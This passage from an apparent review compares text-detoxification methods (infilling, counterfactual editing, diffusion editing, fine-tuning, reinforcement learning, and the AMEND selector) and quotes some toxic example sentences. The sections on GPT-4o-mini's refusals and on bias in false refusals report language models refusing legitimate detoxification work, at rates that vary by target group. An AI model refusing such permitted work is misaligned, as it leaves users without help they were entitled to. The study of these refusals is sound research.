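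A filler can also reverse the meaning of a sentence. Hallinan and colleagues show how CondBERT rewrote the words of the speaker who hated living somewhere because of the black people there. The result begins "well, i could be living here" and goes on to mention "so many other nice people around", which turns a racist complaint into mild praise for the neighbourhood. MaRCo similarly turned the taunt "Your brother is such a girl!" into the compliment "Your brother is such a great guy!" Infilling is prone to this error because opposites fit the same gaps. Both "love" and "hate" fit "I ___ living here", for example. Checking similarity to the original word may not help, since software that learns word meanings from context tends to place opposites close together.

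Other fillers remove most of the sentence's meaning. One text in DynaHate claims that it is valid to call black people inferior. MaRCo rewrites it as "It is totally fair to say that some people are wrong", which is fluent and harmless but almost meaningless. No filler could have kept much more of the meaning, because the claim itself was the harm. CondBERT replaced only the name of the group, with "many of these people", and kept the claim of inferiority. This is concealment, because readers can no longer tell whom the writer was attacking.

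Grammar breaks when the new words don't fit the words kept around them. CondBERT cannot change the "an" in example B, so the filler "person" would give "Only an person". This kind of mistake can happen in many more places in languages with gender and case endings. MaRCo writes from left to right, so it can adapt the words after a replacement but not the words before it. Hallinan and colleagues gave prospective annotators a test that included the rewrite "hey, you're going the wrong direction, the one that is!" The original told someone that the border was the other way. The rewrite is less toxic than the alternative in the test, but it hardly makes sense.

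### Making the smallest change that works

These failures suggest changing as little as possible. Counterfactual editing does this by borrowing a method for explaining classifiers, which asks what would have to be different in a text for the classifier to reach another verdict. Bhan and colleagues noticed that this is nearly the same task as detoxification. Formally, for a text x and a classifier f, the edited text is

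x′ = the text z with the lowest cost c(x, z), such that f(z) ≠ f(x)

Their system, CF-Detox, ranks the words by their importance to a toxicity classifier, masks them step by step, and has a masked language model propose replacements. It searches several chains of edits at once for the lowest cost:

cost = 0.3 × ½(1 − similarity to the original) − probability of being non-toxic

Preserving meaning has little weight in the cost function. Losing all similarity to the original would raise an edit's cost by only 0.15, the same as a drop of 15 percentage points in its probability of being non-toxic. The edits probably stay small mainly because the search changes a few important words at a time.

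CF-Detox can make unnecessary edits even when it changes only a few words. In one example, it made a necessary change by replacing a swear word with "hell", but also replaced "you" with "they" unnecessarily. Bhan and colleagues therefore added a refinement step that measures how much each change contributed to the new classification, then repeats the search using those measurements. This increased the share of original wording kept by nearly 5% on DynaHate and by around 1% to 2% on the other two datasets.

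Bhan and colleagues compared the systems on texts from the same three sources, using only those that a classifier had labeled toxic. A separate toxicity classifier rated 83% to 95% of CF-Detox's edits as non-toxic, depending on the dataset, compared with 92% to 98% for CondBERT and 70% to 82% for MaRCo. CF-Detox scored 85% to 90% for similarity to the original, while the other two scored between 65% and 76%. CF-Detox therefore removes somewhat less toxicity than CondBERT but keeps much more of the text, though some of the extra similarity probably comes from harmful wording it left in.

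The experiment also reverses Hallinan and colleagues' ranking. Five annotators ordered the rewrites of 20 texts from each dataset by toxicity, placing CondBERT's as least toxic on DynaHate and the microaggressions. A likely reason is that the texts were selected because a classifier recognised them as toxic. Such texts contain more openly rude words, which CondBERT's word weights detect. With so few texts and annotators, neither study shows which system is better.

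A more basic weakness of counterfactual editing is that the smallest change that flips a classifier's label may only cause it to misclassify the text. Bhan and colleagues acknowledge that an unreliable classifier will often label a text as detoxified when it is not. Restricting the edit to a few words makes this worse if the harm lies in the text's claim, because removing the claim would take a larger edit than the search is designed to find.

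### Setting the size of the edit with noise

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *EdiText*, dispense with masks. Their editor is a diffusion language model of a different kind from LLaDA-Guard's. It works on numbers that represent the text, and blurs them with random noise instead of hiding words. An encoder first converts the text into a grid of 32 by 64 numbers, x₀. The software then adds noise up to a chosen step t out of 250:

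x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here ε is random noise, and α_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as t increases. At a low t most of the original grid remains, and at a high t the grid is almost pure noise. The diffusion model removes the noise step by step, conditioned on the label "non-toxic", and a decoder turns the cleaned grid back into words. A higher t therefore allows larger changes to the text.

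Lee and colleagues tested the editor on 1,000 toxic responses to questions, which resemble an assistant's answers more than forum comments do. The table gives word overlap and toxicity at increasing levels of noise. Word overlap is a score from 0 to 100 for the word sequences that two texts share (SacreBLEU), and toxicity is the score from OpenAI's moderation service.

| Noise step | Word overlap | Toxicity |
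|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100 | 0.810 |
| 125 | 72.9 | 0.813 |
| 150 | 58.8 | 0.790 |
| 175 | 34.7 | 0.576 |
| 200 | 7.6 | 0.105 |
| 225 | 0.9 | 0.003 |

Without localisation, the noise affects the whole answer, so harmless words disappear along with the harmful ones. The text loses much of its original wording before its toxicity falls, whereas a good editor would remove the harm first and the harmless wording only if it had to. At step 150, the text has lost about 40% of its overlap with the original, but its toxicity has hardly changed. Toxicity becomes low only at step 200, when very little of the original wording is left. A text can share few words with the original and still paraphrase it, but at step 225 the model is close to writing a new answer.

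A gentler version starts from pure noise and uses the original text as a hint. The diffusion model normally receives its own previous guess at the clean text at each step, but Lee and colleagues replace that guess with the encoded original for part of the process. When they used the hint for most of the steps, overlap was 14.9 and toxicity was 0.117. The output was about as harmless as the output from step 200 and had twice the overlap, but its wording was still mostly new.

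Lee and colleagues conclude that EdiText does as well as other methods or better, but that depends on how you measure the size of an edit. They compared systems mainly by Hamming distance, which checks two texts position by position, so inserting one word near the start can make every later position count as changed. At a similar level of word overlap, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model given a simple editing instruction, looks better than EdiText. It scored 31.1 for overlap and 0.347 for toxicity, while EdiText at step 175 scored 34.7 and 0.576. Nobody evaluated the detoxified answers by hand. The only human ratings were of business emails that the systems had made more negative, where EdiText scored 2.78 out of 5 for preserving the content and Qwen scored 2.54, with overlapping margins of error.

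### What has replaced infilling

Models trained on paired examples, and later large language models that need only a prompt, have replaced infilling. They rewrite the whole sentence, so they can change its grammar and word order as well as the insult. Pesaranghader and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a few examples in its prompt, outperformed the best earlier models on ParaDetox and performed comparably to them on APPDIA, another detoxification dataset. By 2025, competition entries such as *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* were adapting massively multilingual models to the task.

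CondBERT is now used mainly as a baseline. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) includes it in the comparison for a new collection of 8,276 hateful texts paired with rewrites by GPT-4o-mini. Infilling is still used where a full rewrite is impractical. It needs no paired examples, which matters for languages that have none, and the models are small. CondBERT has about 110 million parameters and can edit 100 sentences in roughly 30 seconds on one graphics card, so a forum could run it without sending its users' comments to an outside company. LLaDA-Guard's rewriting step also fills masked gaps, but with a much larger model.

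CondBERT-style infilling also leaves the unmasked words unchanged, so it is easy to show a reader exactly what changed. For a rude but valid complaint like example A, where the insults are in separate words, a moderator may need only a small infilling model that marks its replacements.

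## Rewriting the whole sentence

The freedom to change a whole sentence helps with grammar, but it also lets a model alter parts that were harmless.

### Learning from pairs

The most direct way to teach a model to rewrite is to train it on toxic sentences paired with neutral versions written by annotators. Given the toxic sentence, the model predicts the neutral version word by word, and training raises the probability of each word the annotator chose. The model therefore also learns the annotators' habits.

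Logacheva and colleagues collected the ParaDetox pairs by giving crowd workers three tasks. Dementieva and colleagues adapted the same tasks to new languages for TextDetox 2025, the detoxification competition at PAN 2025:

1. Rewrite the sentence politely and keep its main content, or skip it if that is impossible.
2. Compare the original with the rewrite and judge whether they mean the same.
3. Judge whether the rewrite is still offensive.

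The option to skip sentences removes a lot of material. The Japanese annotator for TextDetox went through 3,488 sentences to produce 600 pairs, mostly because the others were toxic throughout. For French, the organisers used Llama 3.1 70B to classify which sentences could be detoxified, and it rejected about half of the highly toxic ones and 22% of the milder ones. A model trained on the remaining pairs therefore gets few examples of the most toxic text and none of sentences that have no acceptable rewrite.

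Even careful human rewriting tends to soften a text's tone. An experienced linguist wrote all 600 French rewrites by hand, and Qwen2.5-72B compared them with the originals. It rated 96% of the rewrites as not offensive, but found a slight change in tone in 62% and less emotional intensity in another 24%. These are one model's judgements, but they suggest that the training data already loses some of the original tone.

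### A language model in the annotators' place

Human-written pairs are expensive, and the people who write them have to read a lot of abuse. *LLM in the Loop* therefore gave all three ParaDetox tasks to GPT-4o-mini. In a trial with 20 toxic sentences, this model had rewritten 16 and the larger GPT-4o 14.

The experiment started from the original ParaDetox sentences to compare human and machine rewrites as training material. A BART model trained on the human pairs scored 0.96 for harmlessness, 0.85 for meaning and 0.71 for fluency. Trained on GPT-4o-mini's pairs, it scored 0.98, 0.70 and 0.91. *LLM in the Loop* calls the two comparable, but a drop of 0.15 in meaning is large for a gain of 0.02 in harmlessness. The fluency gain is real, since crowd workers often leave a comment's grammar unchanged.

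The study also reports how well GPT-4o-mini's checks agree with other automated checks, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. For meaning, kappa was 0.55 between GPT-4o-mini and a rule that accepts any pair with a similarity score above 0.70. For toxicity, it was 0.72 between GPT-4o-mini and a classifier with a threshold of 0.9. Neither comparison includes human ratings, so the figures don't show that GPT-4o-mini's judgments match people's.

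The same procedure then produced ParaDeHate, a collection of hate speech with rewrites. GPT-4o-mini refused 4,103 of the 11,905 texts, about a third, and a more detailed prompt produced rewrites for 474 of those. That leaves 8,276 texts, exactly the size of the finished collection, so the checks for meaning and toxicity seem to have rejected nothing, although they were supposed to replace the human validators. The collection also lacks the 3,629 texts that GPT-4o-mini still refused, which may well include the hardest cases.

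### From ParaGeDi to prompting and fine-tuning

Before ParaDetox, researchers had to work without pairs. ParaGeDi, which Dale and colleagues introduced together with CondBERT in 2021, combines a paraphraser that proposes each next word with a smaller language model that shifts the probabilities towards non-toxic words. On ParaDeHate, ParaGeDi scored 0.95 for harmlessness, 0.72 for meaning and 0.62 for fluency. BART trained on ParaDeHate scored 0.95, 0.78 and 0.71, but it had the advantage of being tested on the kind of rewrites it had learned from.

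Today a developer would usually prompt a large language model or fine-tune one (train it further on pairs). *Text Detoxification* compared these options on 671 online comments from the ParaDetox test set. The last row adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own output.

| Rewrites by | Harmlessness | Meaning | Fluency | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
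| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions only | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, five examples | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, five examples | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| BART, all pairs | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all pairs | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 20% of pairs plus reinforcement learning | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

Llama's poor results with prompting come largely from refusals, which count as failures to detoxify. It refused to rewrite 278 of the 671 sentences with instructions alone and 213 with examples added. The meaning and fluency scores exclude refusals, so Llama's low meaning score means it also changed the meaning a great deal when it did answer.

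The examples in the prompt may have contributed to that. One of them turns a complaint about whom the Catholic church welcomes into "The church is full of unrighteous people", which is a different accusation. A model that copies this pattern will lose meaning too.

### Reinforcement learning with few pairs

The method in the last row of the table has two stages. *Text Detoxification* first fine-tunes the model on 20% of the ParaDetox pairs, leaving out any pair whose two sentences have a similarity below 0.5. The model then practises on all the toxic training sentences without seeing the human rewrites. A reward replaces them:

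R = λ × probability that the rewrite is non-toxic + similarity to the original

A classifier supplies the probability, and λ sets how much harmlessness counts compared with meaning. Training uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO):

1. The model writes four versions of a toxic sentence.
2. The software calculates the reward for each version.
3. It subtracts the average reward of the four and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the version's advantage.
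4. Training makes versions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each step and penalises the model for moving far from where the first stage left it.

Here are four possible rewrites of example A, the complaint about the late parcel, with invented scores and λ set to 1.

| Version | Non-toxic | Similarity | Reward | Advantage |
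|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both insults removed | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.85 | 1.53 |
| Only "damn" removed | 0.30 | 0.97 | 1.27 | −0.45 |
| A thank-you note | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.44 | 0.13 |
| Unchanged | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 | −1.20 |

The good edit clearly scores highest. But the thank-you note also scores slightly above average, because its harmlessness makes up for its lost meaning, so training would make such notes a little more likely. Setting λ to 0.5 would push the note below average, so training would discourage it, but would also lift the version that still contains "clowns" to about average, so training would do little to discourage that mistake.

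If all four versions get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that sentence. This may explain why using more pairs in the first stage did not help. The joint score was 0.70 with 20% of the pairs but 0.67 with 30% or 40%, and *Text Detoxification* suggests that a model that has memorised good answers produces less varied versions. But the differences in score are small for a test of 671 sentences.

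The method gave Llama a higher joint score than fine-tuning on all the pairs did, and a higher score than the human rewrites received. The comparison with the human rewrites means little, because the meaning score is higher for text closer to the toxic original, and people had changed more. The 20% figure also probably somewhat understates the human work the method relied on, because the classifier in the reward learned from labelled sentences in the training set.

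The gains on unfamiliar text are more convincing. On comments from a dataset made for DetoxLLM, which explains its edits, Llama's joint score rose from 0.44 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.51 with the new method, and on a third dataset it rose from 0.69 to 0.73. But the evaluation classifier still classified 29% of the rewrites as toxic for the DetoxLLM comments, many of which contain links, usernames and emoji. According to *Text Detoxification*, the method also handles implicit toxicity poorly because the training data contains little of it.

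Reinforcement learning could not replace the pairs altogether. Without the first stage, the joint score was only 0.53. The model can learn only from good rewrites it already produces occasionally, and an untrained Llama produces too few.

### TextDetox 2025

The TextDetox 2025 competition tested systems on 600 toxic sentences in each of 15 languages. Teams received 400 training pairs per language for Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Ukrainian, and none for Italian, French, Hebrew, Hinglish, Japanese and Tatar. The table gives average joint scores from the automatic evaluation, which used different measures from those in the previous table.

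| System | Nine languages with pairs | Six without |
|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.854 | 0.847 |
| GemDetox | 0.685 | 0.643 |
| MetaDetox | 0.685 | 0.609 |
| mT0, fine-tuned on the nine languages | 0.675 | 0.572 |
| GPT-4 with a simple prompt | 0.637 | 0.579 |
| Deleting listed words | 0.536 | 0.510 |
| Translating into English and back | 0.481 | 0.342 |
| No change at all | 0.475 | 0.482 |

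Copying the input earns almost half a point, so the gaps between systems matter more than the scores themselves. Only four teams beat mT0, a multilingual model from the previous year's competition, on the nine languages. Two of the four built on mT0 itself, and one of those matched its scores exactly in eight languages. MetaDetox, by contrast, did no training. It prompted DeepSeek to reason step by step and write several versions, then chose among them by similarity and toxicity. (The order at the top changed when the organisers rescored the entries with a language model as the judge.)

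*GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* describes the winning system, a fine-tuned version of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. To cover the six languages without pairs, the team translated all 3,600 human pairs into each of them. It then used its own model to generate more rewrites and kept those that passed a filter. For each new sentence, the prompt includes three similar examples, a list of the toxic words found, and instructions to identify the toxic part, work out the meaning, rewrite the sentence and check the result.

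In the team's development tests on the languages with pairs, adding examples to the prompt of a smaller Gemma raised the joint score by 0.022, and moving to the 12-billion-parameter model added 0.059. Step-by-step instructions added just 0.007. The later rounds of training added 0.042 on these languages and 0.050 on the languages without pairs. GemDetox also writes three versions of each sentence and keeps the one with the best joint score, which it calculates using a human reference rewrite. A forum editing new comments would have no such reference, so it should expect somewhat worse results.

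Results varied among the languages without training pairs. GemDetox scored 0.802 in French, its best result in any language, and 0.784 in Italian. mT0 also did well in Italian, probably because its training included Spanish. In Tatar, though, GemDetox scored 0.556, less than deleting the listed words (0.573). The best Tatar system combined mT0 with a list of replacement words and scored 0.617. In Hinglish, GPT-4 and mT0 both scored lower than an unedited copy of the text.

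Having pairs did not guarantee success either. In Amharic, GemDetox scored 0.446, again below an unedited copy, and its developers found that roughly 30% of the Amharic rewrites they sampled were ungrammatical or meaningless. They conclude that the best predictor of results is how well resourced a language is in general. The Amharic result fits that conclusion, since Gemma was presumably trained on little Amharic and 400 pairs were not enough to make up for it.

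In the developers' examples, the system also replaced strong insults with milder ones. In French and Italian, it changed vulgar words for people to that language's word for "idiots". In Hebrew, where the test sentences mix insults with political disapproval, it sometimes deleted legitimate criticism and sometimes left the hostility in.

### Complaints that come out too polite

Over-modification can turn an angry message into a pleasant one. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a customer who complains rudely about a slow delivery, much as in example A. A word filter blocks the message. A typical language model makes it so courteous that the service agent takes it for a suggestion, and the parcel remains delayed.

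To measure this problem, they built ToxiRewriteCN, a dataset of 1,556 Chinese texts with rewrites that remove the abuse and keep the anger. Just over half are single sentences with direct insults, and 40% are dialogues with one exchange. The rest are insults written with emoji (3.2%), insults disguised as similar-sounding words (2.5%) and longer dialogues (2.2%).

The texts came from existing collections, excluding hate speech and attacks on groups. Qwen-Max drafted rewrites for 5,132 of them, and three annotators reviewed the drafts. They accepted 482, corrected 1,085, dropped 709 because the original wasn't toxic, and dropped 2,856 because it was too toxic. A final check removed 11 more. So fewer than a third of the usable drafts needed no correction, and the dataset covers only mild toxicity.

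Some of the language marked as toxic is very mild. The most frequent marked word, the Chinese for "disgusting", occurs 230 times. If a diner calls a meal disgusting, the word expresses the complaint, so it is debatable whether an editor should change it.

Wang and colleagues gave 17 language models the same instructions, without examples. A classifier then labeled each rewrite as still toxic, harmless with the original feeling kept, or too polite. The table shows the results for five of the models.

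| Model | Still toxic | Feeling kept | Too polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.3% | 67.2% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.9% | 57.8% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.4% | 58.6% | 5.0% |
| o1 | 38.5% | 56.8% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.0% | 43.4% | 21.5% |

Excessive politeness is a problem, but leftover toxicity was more common for 16 of the 17 models, all except DeepSeek-R1. The models that were rarely too polite, such as o1, also left the most toxicity. Llama 3 8B did badly on both, so the two failures don't always trade off against each other. The classifier was trained on ToxiRewriteCN's own rewrites, so it may favour outputs that resemble them. Newer models may also do better than these.

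A text can still be toxic after the marked words are removed, as the emoji insults show. For single sentences, o1 removed all the marked words from 96% of the texts, and a toxicity classifier accepted 90% of the results. For emoji insults, it removed all the marked words from 84%, but the classifier accepted only 37%. These figures are rough because they cover only about 49 texts, but the gap is too wide to ignore. Longer dialogues were even harder for the best models. The classifier accepted fewer than 56% of the rewrites from GPT-4o and Qwen-Max, because the hostility often built up over several turns.

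Annotators compared a rewrite that kept the writer's feeling with a polite one for each of 100 texts, and they preferred the first 79 times. They were asked which version better preserved the writer's intent while removing the toxicity, so the result reflects the writer's interests. A service agent who has to read such messages all day might choose differently.

Fine-tuning on a fairly small set of good examples also helps. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 of their texts, guided by reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had produced. On the remaining 556 texts, the share of rewrites that kept the feeling rose by 22 points to 67%, and the share that the toxicity classifier accepted rose from 73% to 84%.

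### Refusals to detoxify

When a model refuses to rewrite a comment, the software has to block it, publish it unedited or try something else. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, published in January 2026, examined how often models refuse and whose abuse this affects. It tested nine models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. None dates from 2026, so its refusal rates may not hold for current models.

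Each model received toxic English posts from three datasets with the instruction "Detoxify the text while preserving the original meaning." Another model, Phi-4, labeled which answers were refusals, and it counted rewrites with unsolicited moral advice as refusals too. In a check of 200 answers, Phi-4 agreed with one human annotator 83.5% of the time, while the two human annotators agreed with each other 94.5%.

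Refusal rates depended heavily on the material. Mixtral refused 3.7% of the ParaDetox sentences, the lowest rate on that dataset, but 32.5% of the posts in HateXplain, the highest rate in the study. HateXplain contains many more names of social groups. Only about 20% of the HateXplain posts that models refused contained swear words, so bad language can't have caused most of these refusals.

To compare target groups, the study calculates a bias ratio:

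bias ratio = group's share of the refusals ÷ group's share of the dataset

Nationality had the highest average ratio of its share of refusals to its share of posts, at 1.63. At that ratio, if 10% of the posts concern nationality, 16.3% of the refusals do. Religion followed at 1.49 and political ideology at 1.36, while gender and sex had the lowest ratio, 0.81. An editing system built on these models would therefore offer less protection against abuse about nationality or religion than about sex.

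The ratios do not show why models refused posts about some groups more often. Models were also more likely to refuse posts that were more toxic, and the ratios do not adjust for this. If the posts about nationality were more toxic, their ratio would be high even if the target group had no effect on refusals. The people targeted by the unedited abuse are worse off either way, but the remedy depends on the cause.

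GPT-4o-mini refused only 0.44% of toxic posts in Chinese, so the proposed remedy is to translate English posts into Chinese, have the model detoxify them, and translate the results back. On HateXplain, this cut refusals from 11.78% to 1.09%.

That figure measures whether the model answers, and there is little evidence that it answers well. The toxicity scores reported for the method cover the posts that the model still refused, so they don't show whether the finished rewrites are harmless. The study suggests that refusals may be rare in Chinese because models fail to recognise harmful Chinese text, in which case they may also leave the harm in. Translating twice can also lose meaning, and in TextDetox 2025 a similar method that translated through English did worse than no editing in the six languages without pairs.

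Fine-tuning seems to be a more direct way to reduce refusals. *Text Detoxification* reports that reinforcement learning alone cut Llama's refusals from 278 to 99 out of 671, and it mentions no refusals by the Llama versions that were first trained on pairs. But a model that never refuses will also try to rewrite threats and other texts that have no harmless version, so the software still needs a way to set those aside.

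## Choosing between a narrow and a broad edit

A narrow edit changes only the words that carry the harm, while a broad edit may change the whole sentence. A narrow edit is enough for example A, the rude complaint about a late parcel. In example B, "Only an idiot would vote for this budget", a narrow edit can easily leave the sentence still slighting the budget's supporters, while a broad one can turn it into a vague plea for calm debate. Because narrow edits risk residual harm and broad edits risk over-modification, a developer has to decide how much freedom to give the model, or have software choose between several versions.

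Language models can make broad edits even when asked for narrow ones. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models significantly changed the meaning of people's essays even when the prompt asked only for grammar edits. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) found that leading models change far more code than necessary when they fix a bug.

### Sixty sentences rewritten in two ways

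Park compared the two kinds of edit in July 2026 by having Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrite 60 English sentences twice, once for each kind of edit. For the narrow edit, Park listed the harmful words and told the model to rewrite only those, so that the sentence became non-toxic. For the broad edit, Park gave no list and asked for a respectful and appropriate version. Both prompts included an instruction to preserve the meaning as much as possible.

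Park supplied 30 of the sentences, avoiding slurs and explicit attacks on protected groups, and took the other 30 from the hate-speech dataset HateXplain. Half of the 60 were classed as "strong" and half as "mild". Sentences that HateXplain labeled hate speech counted as strong and those it labeled offensive counted as mild, and Park classified the rest. All 31 annotators compared every pair without knowing which prompt had produced which version. A version won a sentence if more annotators chose it than chose the other version or "no clear difference".

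| Group | Free rewrite won | Guided edit won | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (30) | 13 | 14 | 3 |
| Mild (30) | 26 | 1 | 3 |
| All (60) | 39 | 15 | 6 |

Free rewriting won easily only on the milder sentences, and this difference between the groups is very unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.0001). The result is surprising because one would expect worse abuse to need the broader rewrite.

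The annotators also gave a main reason for each choice. Those who preferred the guided edit mostly said that it avoided unnecessary changes (42%) or kept the meaning better (27%). Those who preferred the free rewrite mostly said that the guided edit left too much harm (36%) or that the rewrite removed toxicity more effectively (29%). Park attributes the contrast between the groups to these two risks, changing too much and leaving harm in. But the published reasons are divided by winning version, not by group, so we can't tell from them why the results for the mild sentences were so different.

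Two sentences from the strong group help to explain the votes. The first used a swear word to call someone a waste of space. The guided edit removed the swear word and left "You're a waste of space", while the free rewrite was "You don't seem to be contributing much right now." Annotators preferred the free rewrite by 25 to 4. The second was "You're a liar and a fraud. Everyone knows you're fake." The guided edit said that the person was "not being entirely honest" and that some might doubt their authenticity. The free rewrite dropped the accusation, suggesting that there might be a misunderstanding and offering to clarify it. Annotators preferred the guided edit by 23 to 8.

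The third sentence, in the mild group, began "That was a dumb comment". The guided edit lost by 26 to 4 after replacing "dumb" with "thoughtful", which reversed the criticism. This is weak evidence against narrow edits, because replacing "dumb" with "careless" would have kept the criticism. Some of the 26-to-1 result may therefore reflect bad replacements by a small model.

Park notes that the study covers only one set of English sentences, one model and one output per prompt, and that nobody checked the division into strong and mild. The harmful words came from human annotators or from Park's own materials, whereas a working system would have to find them itself and would make mistakes. The prompts also differ in the list of words, the instruction to edit locally and the standard they set, so the study can't show which difference affected the results. The free rewrites were meant to be "respectful",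 a higher standard than "non-toxic", which may have helped them with annotators who were judging how well the harm had been removed. Park advises against using the strong and mild groups to decide which kind of edit a new sentence should get.

### Readers and writers

An older and larger experiment also found that readers like broad edits. In *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024) trained four versions of a model to rewrite people's online arguments. The reward was a weighted sum of appropriateness and similarity to the original, with different weights for each version. A classifier judged 96% of the rewrites appropriate when the reward ignored similarity, but 37% when similarity counted for more than appropriateness. Annotators rated the first of these versions 2.65 out of 5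 for preserving the meaning, and the second 4.75.

For each of 225 arguments, annotators then ranked six rewrites, one of them by a person. Rewrites from the model trained on appropriateness alone came first for 45% of the arguments, and those from the model that put the most weight on similarity came last for 52%. The annotators' favourite rewrites had therefore lost the most meaning. In rare cases, the appropriateness-only model reversed or neutralised the writer's stance, for instance by changing "not" to "is".

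The annotators ranked the rewrites by overall quality and appropriateness, and Ziegenbein and colleagues acknowledge that writers might judge them differently. So it seems reasonable to allow broader edits when a moderator is protecting readers than when an app is suggesting calmer wording to an author.

### The weight can decide the winner

Software that has to choose between two rewrites often combines their scores into one number. Park tried a simple version of this:

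Q = λ × fall in toxicity + (1 − λ) × similarity to the original

On the 30 HateXplain sentences, the guided edits averaged 0.911 for similarity and lowered toxicity by 0.424. The free rewrites averaged 0.862 and lowered it by 0.527. Which of them wins depends on λ, the weight on toxicity:

| λ | Guided edit wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 86.7% |
| 0.2 | 70.0% |
| 0.4 | 43.3% |
| 0.6 | 30.0% |
| 0.8 | 26.7% |
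| 1 | 23.3% |

The rewrites are the same in every row, so a developer could make either strategy look better just by choosing λ. Even equal weights (λ = 0.5) give toxicity about twice as much influence as similarity on the average result, because the two strategies differ by 0.103 on toxicity but only 0.049 on similarity. Their averages are equal when λ is about 0.32. Similarity is also biased towards narrow edits, since measures that compare only the input and output perform poorly when a text needs substantial rewording, as *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* points out.

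Park repeated the calculation at λ = 0.6 with five models and 300 HateXplain sentences. The guided edits won between 21% and 37% of the time, depending on the model. None of the models showed a contrast like the one in the human votes. The guided edits' win rate for hate speech ranged from 6 points below to 8 points above their win rate for offensive language. However, most of these sentences were not in the human study, so the model scores and the human votes mostly cover different material.

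The language models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini offer a fairer comparison because they judged the same 60 pairs as the annotators. They chose the free rewrite for 42 and 46 of the sentences, respectively, which matched the annotators' overall preference. But the guided edit's share of the decided sentences differed between the strong and mild groups by only 2 or 3 percentage points for the models, compared with 48 for the annotators.

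The two model judges matched the annotators' choice on 67% and 69% of the sentences that both the judge and the annotators had decided. Always picking the free rewrite would have scored higher, matching the annotators on 39 of the 54 sentences they decided, or 72%. A developer who relied on either model would conclude that free rewriting is almost always better, and would miss that the annotators were evenly split on the strong sentences.

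### AMEND and its minimum scores

A weighted sum has a deeper problem than the choice of weights, which is that an excellent score for harmlessness can make up for a lost meaning. Wang (2026), in *AMEND*, proposes a system that sets minimum scores for meaning and fluency before it ranks anything. The latest version, AMEND Lite, works as follows:

1. A language model rewrites the sentence in three roles. The minimal editor changes only the harmful words. The tone rewriter turns hostility into firm but civil language. The paraphraser may restructure the sentence but must keep its facts, negations and requests.
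2. Three critics score each version for toxicity (T), meaning (S) and fluency (F). Each critic judges one quality and does not know which role wrote the text.
3. The software discards any version with a meaning score below 0.72 or a fluency score below 0.70.
4. It ranks the remaining versions by U = 0.55 × (1 − T) + 0.30 × S + 0.15 × F.
5. If the toxicity critic still finds harmful words in the winner, the minimal editor gets one chance to repair them. The software keeps the repair only if it meets both minimums and either lowers the toxicity or leaves fewer harmful words.

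Suppose one rewrite of the parcel complaint changes the subject to the weather, and another keeps the complaint but also a little of the rudeness. With invented scores, they compare like this:

| Version | Toxicity | Meaning | Fluency | U | Meets the minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the subject | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.80 | No |
| Keeps the complaint | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.78 | Yes |

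The remark about the weather gets weighted scores of 0.539 for harmlessness, 0.120 for meaning and 0.143 for fluency, which add up to 0.80. The faithful rewrite gets 0.385, 0.255 and 0.143, or 0.78. A plain weighted sum would choose the remark about the weather. The minimum for meaning excludes that remark, leaving the faithful rewrite, which keeps the customer's complaint.

AMEND has no equivalent minimum for harmlessness. If every harmless version changes the meaning too much, it picks one that is still toxic. If no version meets the minimums, it accepts none and records the one that came closest. AMEND thus puts keeping the meaning ahead of removing harm, which suits rude complaints. This would be a bad rule for example C, the courteous answer with dangerous instructions. An edit that removed the instructions would probably fail the minimum for meaning, while a smooth paraphrase of them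 would pass.

Repair is limited to one round because in an earlier version that allowed three, the extra rounds raised the joint score by only 0.006, which could easily be chance. They also sometimes made the text worse. In one case the toxicity score rose from 0.08 after the first round to 0.78 after the second.

### How AMEND performed

Wang tested AMEND on English comments from ParaDetox, using a compressed version of Qwen3.5 4B, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. The table gives the results for the first 100 sentences. "Word overlap" compares the rewrite with the original sentence.

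| Rewrites by | No listed word left | Word overlap | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal editor | 59% | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Paraphraser | 70% | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Tone rewriter | 75% | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| AMEND, one round | 80% | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Of the three roles used alone, the minimal editor kept the most words but also left the most harm. Choosing among the three beat the best single role by 0.051 (95% confidence interval 0.022 to 0.081). AMEND chose the minimal editor's version in 57% of cases, the tone rewriter's in 36% and the paraphraser's in 7%. This fits the idea that the right breadth of edit varies from sentence to sentence, at least in the critics' judgement.

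On another 100 sentences, AMEND Lite scored 0.660 and the three-round version 0.611. The repair's contribution is unclear because AMEND Lite averaged only 1.007 rounds per sentence, so it can't have used the repair often. It made 28% fewer requests to the model, but only by reusing some scores from the other system's run. Without them, it would have made about 6% fewer.

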